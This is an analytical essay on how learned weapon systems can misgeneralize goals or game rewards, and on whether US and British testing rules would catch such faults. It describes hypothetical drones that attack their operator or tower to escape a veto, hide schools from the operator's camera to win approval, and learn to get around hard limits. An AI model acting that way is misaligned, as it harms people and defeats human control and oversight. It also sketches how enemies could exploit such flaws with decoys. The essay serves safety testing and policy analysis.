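Correct labels don't determine which concept a program learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a program trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The program may learn to predict whether the code is correct, or whether a human engineer would say it is. These predictions are the same throughout training and differ only later, on code designed to fool the engineer.

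The dispute is about more than words, because the robot arms show that a wrong label and a wrong goal can be separate faults. Zhang and colleagues measured π0.5's attention, the weight the model gives to each part of an image when it processes a word. After they moved a wine bottle, attention to its new position rose from 0 to 30 percent. But in most trials with moved objects, the arm still went to the old place.

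Zhang and colleagues then blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction affects the arm. One passes through the image and helps the model locate the object, while the other goes directly from the words to the movements. By a stricter count than before, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model often had the information it needed to find the object, but the direct route overrode it.

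Jiang and colleagues found that they could read from the models' internal signals which object a robot had been asked to pick up, even though the robots usually picked up a different one. A recogniser can't fail in this way, because it only outputs a label. Its fault is therefore better called a "shortcut", and the term "wrong goal" is better kept for systems that act.

### A learned recogniser in a hand-coded weapon

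Many weapons may combine a learned recogniser, which marks the target, with hand-written code that steers toward the mark. Suppose the recogniser's training pictures always showed launchers beside radars, and it learned to mark radars as launchers. The steering code keeps the mark centred in the picture and takes the drone around obstacles. Near the airport, this drone behaves exactly like the one trained by reward.

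Langosco and colleagues' test uses only the drone's path, so it would classify both drones as agents that pursue radars. The hand-coded drone persists because programmers wrote it to, but its mistake came from training. A wrong label can therefore give the whole weapon a wrong goal when other code acts on it, even though the recogniser itself doesn't pursue anything.

The hand-coded drone is easier to investigate and repair. It can record "launcher, 97 percent" beside a picture of an airport, so anyone who reads the record can see the mistake. Engineers can then retrain the recogniser without changing the steering.

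A policy that turns images directly into movements may never produce a label for investigators to check. Even if they could extract a label from its internal signals, that label might be correct, because a drone that failed the way π0.5 did could locate the launcher and still fly to the radar.

### What an enemy adds

An enemy can deliberately create conditions that were rare or absent in training. Suppose launchers stood apart from radars in 1 percent of training flights. The radar-seeking drone would lose about 1 point per 100 flights, which its engineers might not notice. An enemy who discovered the weakness could move every launcher away from its radar, and the drone would miss them all.

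The enemy might be able to discover this flaw just by watching where the drones crashed, without knowing anything about neural networks. It could then park an old radar in an empty field to waste the drones, or beside a school to discredit the side that launched them. Any working radar would attract these drones, whereas a decoy for drones that seek launchers has to look like a launcher.

A recogniser that has learned the right concept can still mistake a good inflatable launcher for a real one, but one that has learned to predict what human analysts would say is easier to fool. If analysts labelled its training data, a decoy that would fool them would also fool the recogniser, even if its heat sensor could have shown that the launcher had no engine. Drones that have learned to follow a leader might follow an enemy impostor, as Shah and colleagues' agent followed the wrong bot.

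No published experiment tests real decoys against a weapon with a misgeneralized goal. The closest evidence comes from a training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, in which a second program, the adversary, plays a role much like the enemy's. It looks for situations in which the agent does worst compared with what was possible. This shortfall is called regret:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

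where V(π, θ) is the average score of policy π in situation θ, and the maximum is the best score that any policy π′ could achieve there. If the two drones were the only policies available, and hitting a lone military radar scored 0, their results would be:

| Policy | Score, launcher beside radar | Score, launcher apart from radar | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks launchers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
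| Seeks radars | 0.99 | 0 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training maximises the average score, so it favours the radar-seeker when launchers are rarely separated from their radars. Training that minimises the largest regret favours the launcher-seeker however rare such cases are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under idealised training, this approach prevents goal misgeneralization. In one of their tasks, a mouse searched for cheese that was usually in a corner. Ordinary training worked only when about 10 percent of mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while every adversarial method they tried worked with 1 percent.

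The methods worked less well when the adversary had poor information. Calculating regret requires the best possible score. In a task with keys and chests, where the adversary had to estimate that score from earlier attempts, one adversarial method did worse than ordinary training. An adversary that could only replay existing mazes also didn't help if none of those mazes distinguished between the two goals. An adversary that edited mazes could still succeed in that case, as long as its edits could produce a maze that did.

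A drone's simulator would impose the same limit. The proof covers only situations that the simulator can represent, while an enemy can use anything available on the battlefield. If the simulator can't place a launcher without a radar, the adversary will never find the weakness. An enemy could expose it by driving one launcher into a wood, away from its radar.

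## Would testing and weapons rules catch these failures?

Testing would catch most specification gaming if testers checked the weapon's behavior as well as its score. It would catch goal misgeneralization only if the tests separated features that had always occurred together in training. US rules on autonomous weapons require realistic testing and, for some weapons, a review by senior officials, but they do not require anyone to find out what goal a trained system has learned.

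### Watching the flights as well as the score

Specification gaming tends to be visible by the end of training, because by then the system is usually repeating any exploit that raises its score. The toy drone's engineers could still miss its attacks on the operator if they looked only at average scores, which would be high.

The simplest remedy is to watch recordings. Out of ten million simulated flights, a team could watch fifty of the highest-scoring ones and fifty picked at random. An exploit is most likely to appear among the high scorers, while the random flights show whether the system does it routinely. The reviewers need a view of the whole scene, because a drone that has learned to keep a nearby school out of its camera's frame would seem to do nothing wrong in its own video. Reviewers can also mistake an exploit for skill. Watching Falco's head-on attacks did not settle which they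 were.

Testers can also measure success in a way that was not used in training. If a recogniser scored a search drone during training, people should count the launchers that the finished drone finds. A drone that had learned to visit farm trailers, because the recogniser mistook them for launchers, would have a high training score but a low count. A second recogniser could do the counting with less human work, but if both had learned from the same photographs, both might make the same mistake.

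Engineers can test how a drone responds to its operator by running the finished policy with a simulated operator who refuses, answers late or goes silent. They should record whether the drone holds fire and whether it moves toward anything that the veto depends on. The refusal rate strongly affects how many missions they need to run. In one version of the toy mission, attacking the operator increased the drone's reward only after at least seven refusals out of ten, which happened in about one mission in a hundred at the ordinary refusal rate of 30 percent. Even if the drone attacked every time this happened, testers would need about 280 missions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one attack. If they raised the refusal rate to 70 percent, seven or more refusals would occur in 65 percent of missions, and three missions would be enough.

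This test works only if the drone can hit the simulated operator and tower. Even then, passing it in simulation is weak evidence about a policy that has learned to behave differently in the real run, as Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy did.

### Separating what training kept together

Goal misgeneralization gives no such warning during training. The drone that has learned to seek radars destroys the launcher in 99 percent of its training flights, so a reviewer who watches the recordings sees it hit the intended target almost every time.

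More flights of the same kind do little to reveal the fault. If the launcher always stands beside its radar, even a million test flights won't show it. If the launcher stands apart from its radar in 1 percent of flights, 300 flights will include about three such cases. The drone will miss all three, but it will also miss about three launchers for ordinary reasons, so the testers may see only about six misses and a success rate of 98 percent. If they put every launcher on its own, a handful of flights will expose the fault.

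Testers therefore have to work out which features always appeared together in the training data. For a recogniser, the obvious feature to check is the background. Testers can hide the vehicle and score the recogniser on the background alone, or put the vehicle on different ground and see whether the label changes, as researchers have done with MSTAR. Both tests are cheap because they reuse existing images, but neither detects a shortcut on the vehicle itself. Suppose an army trains its recogniser on captured launchers, and its mechanics have removed the side panels from all of them. A recogniser that relied on the missing panels would pass both tests, because it would do no better than guessing on the background alone and would stay accurate on any ground. It would then fail to recognise a complete launcher in the field. Background swaps can also wrongly suggest that a recogniser relies on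 the background, because a pasted vehicle lacks the shadows and radar echoes that its new surroundings would produce.

A trial at an independent site changes many conditions at once, including some that nobody thought of. The testers take other vehicles of the same type to different ground, with a different crew and on a different date, and keep all of these images out of training. This is much more expensive, and it misses any reliance on features that the sites have in common. If the army owns only two enemy launchers and parks them with their engines off at every site, a recogniser with a heat sensor could learn to identify launchers by their cold engines. A drop in accuracy at a new site also doesn't show which change caused it. This was true of the Air Force recogniser that failed its trial in 2021 after several conditions changed at once. Testers could then have changed one condition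 at a time to find the cause.

Engineers can test a policy by rearranging the simulated world. They can move the launcher, switch off its radar, add an airport, or make a friendly boat the fastest on the water. Testing 20 suspected coincidences one at a time takes only 20 set-ups, but testing every pair takes another 190. The list of suspected coincidences will also be incomplete, especially if the people who write it built the simulator and never noticed that their launchers all stood beside radars. An outside team might notice. An adversarial program can search automatically for arrangements that expose failures, but only among those the simulator can produce.

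### Limits that training cannot change

Engineers can also put hand-written code between the learned part and the weapon. This code might block a shot outside a permitted area, after a time limit, or without valid approval from the operator. It blocks the shot regardless of why the system chose it, so it can stop harm from gaming, goal misgeneralization and incompetence. However, engineers must be able to define the forbidden action using something the code can measure reliably, such as position or time.

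An attack on the operator meets that condition because the operator's position is known. An attack on an airport's radar also meets it if the airport is on a no-strike list. An attack on the ambulance launch does not, because the launch moves and a position check can't distinguish it from any other boat inside the permitted area. A rule against firing at ambulances would need a recogniser to identify them, and that recogniser could also have learned a shortcut.

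Hard limits don't prevent gaming that stays within them. A drone that chooses its camera angle to win the operator's approval breaks no limit, because it fires only with permission. Engineers also have to decide whether the limits should apply during training. If they do, the policy can learn to get around them, as the toy drone did when it shot the tower instead of the operator. If engineers add the limits after training, the policy won't have learned to get around them, but it may behave unpredictably when they block a shot.

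### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09 covers much of this in general terms. It requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to go through "verification and validation", meaning checks that engineers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose. The weapon must also pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The tests must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", a phrase broad enough to cover a drone that has learned to attack its own communication tower.

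Weapons that contain AI must undergo two further tests. One must confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", which offers little protection if the requirements are wrong. The other must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system's autonomy algorithms on new data. That would help an army repair a recogniser after an enemy found its weakness, though a hurried repair could introduce a new shortcut.

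The directive also requires retesting. Any change made to a weapon after its initial operational tests must be checked to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. If an enemy began to park launchers away from their radars, the weapon would need more tests, but the service would recognize this only if it knew that the distance mattered.

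These rules don't clearly cover retraining. A weapon that has passed the senior review needs another review if its "system algorithms", among other things, differ substantially from the approved version. Retraining a recogniser on new pictures can change every parameter without changing any of its code. The directive doesn't specify whether that counts as a different algorithm. For testing purposes it should, because the retrained recogniser may rely on different features.

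The directive does not mention reward functions or learned objectives. Its closest provisions require senior reviewers to verify that a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to non-targets, and require designers to build in ways to detect unintended consequences and shut down a system that misbehaves. One official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For the AI, the corresponding duty is to turn the department's five ethical principles, which are as general as "reliable" and "governable", into testable requirements. A test team could run every test described above under the directive's authority, but it could probably also comply without running them.

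### Would the review have caught Hamilton's drone?

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who dismissed Colonel Hamilton's story, relied on the military's review process to catch such a drone. Under the directive's senior review, three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Before approving fielding, they check, among other things, that operators can deactivate the weapon, that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

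Hamilton's drone might never have reached those officials, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode. The drone would probably have counted as semi-autonomous, since an operator had to approve each strike. The exemption depends on what a weapon's makers intend, not on what its policy has learned, so it could have covered even a drone that had learned to kill its operator to escape a veto.

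Other weapons can avoid the senior review too. Just Security reports that the military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous, purely as a matter of policy. The directive also exempts supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attacks by firing at equipment rather than people, so a modern counterpart of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado might not need the review. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

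But exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary testing and a legal review. Ordinary testing would very probably have caught the drone that Hamilton described, because it habitually attacked its operator and scored more points than an obedient drone could. Shanahan was therefore probably right that such a drone would not have reached the field, although test engineers would deserve more of the credit than senior officials. The review could not have prevented the behaviour from developing, because early training in a simulator usually comes before formal development.

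Shanahan's confidence is harder to justify for a flaw that appears rarely or looks like success. A drone that hides schools from its operator, or one that seeks radars, could reach the senior officials with excellent test results that give them no reason to doubt it. Outsiders also cannot check how well the review has worked in the past. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

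### The British alternative

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across British defence, whatever the system's degree of autonomy. That includes planning software and learned recognisers, even when a person makes the final choice of target. Hamilton's drone would have been covered even though an operator approved its strikes.

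JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and it builds on five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One principle requires the people responsible for a system to reduce the risk of unintended harm when they introduce it and as it learns, changes or moves to a new use. This fits goal misgeneralization, which appears when a system moves to new conditions. But the five principles, like the American ones, do not refer to reward functions or learned goals. A team following the principle would still have to work out for itself which coincidences in training to break.

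### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until September 3 to issue an updated directive. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so we don't know whether the Pentagon has finished the update or what it changes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the memorandum's annual reviews put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

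The memorandum gives some indication of what the update should contain, but its aims are in tension. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the AI they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The new directive has to be consistent with both instructions.

The word "steerable" is the most relevant to learned objectives. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". A drone trained to destroy launchers fails this standard if it pursues radars instead, but one that games its reward function could pass because it pursues the objective it was given. The definition of robustness also helps, since it covers performance outside the intended operating conditions. The 2023 text gives testers no reason to look for misgeneralized goals, but they would have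 one if the Pentagon wrote both definitions into its test requirements.

Such details may appear in other documents first. The memorandum gave defense and intelligence officials until October 3 to send two White House advisers standard methods for testing AI, for publication "where appropriate". It also called for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress had already required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI.

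Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a rushed revision would weaken the existing safeguards. In his letter of June 12, Gallego (2026) put six questions to the defense secretary, including some on friendly fire, harm to civilians in host countries and what the Pentagon tells its allies. None is about the goals a weapon has learned. The closest is about how the Pentagon will prevent adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. An enemy could do this by parking an old radar beside a school to attract radar-seeking drones.

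The directive's 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it explains neither what level is appropriate nor who decides. A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Even then, the operator would stop the radar-seeking drone only if they could see the airport in time. The Patriot crew in 2003 were in the loop but had only about a minute to act.

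### The drafts in Congress

Committees in both houses of Congress put their own rules into drafts of the defense bill for fiscal 2027, but neither draft had become law by early December. The Senate version is more detailed, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It would write the Pentagon's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and require that operators be able to intervene and take manual control.

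Another of its provisions, which bears more directly on learned failures, would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These records would help most with a drone whose recogniser can log the labels it assigns. If a policy instead turns images directly into movements, investigators would have only its inputs and the drone's flight path.

The Senate draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be the most useful provision against goal misgeneralization in the field. A single drone crash beside a radar looks like an accident, but a shared database showing twenty of them might prompt someone to investigate what the drones had learned. The repository would depend on units reporting their near misses, including strikes that missed a launcher and hit nothing important.

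The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon, but it would extend the directive from weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change". The directive would then cover planning agents built on language models, the kind of software for which the evidence of gaming is strongest.

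Any of these rules would need people to carry them out. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Trials at independent sites, with vehicles and crews that played no part in training, are among the most expensive tests the office could run.
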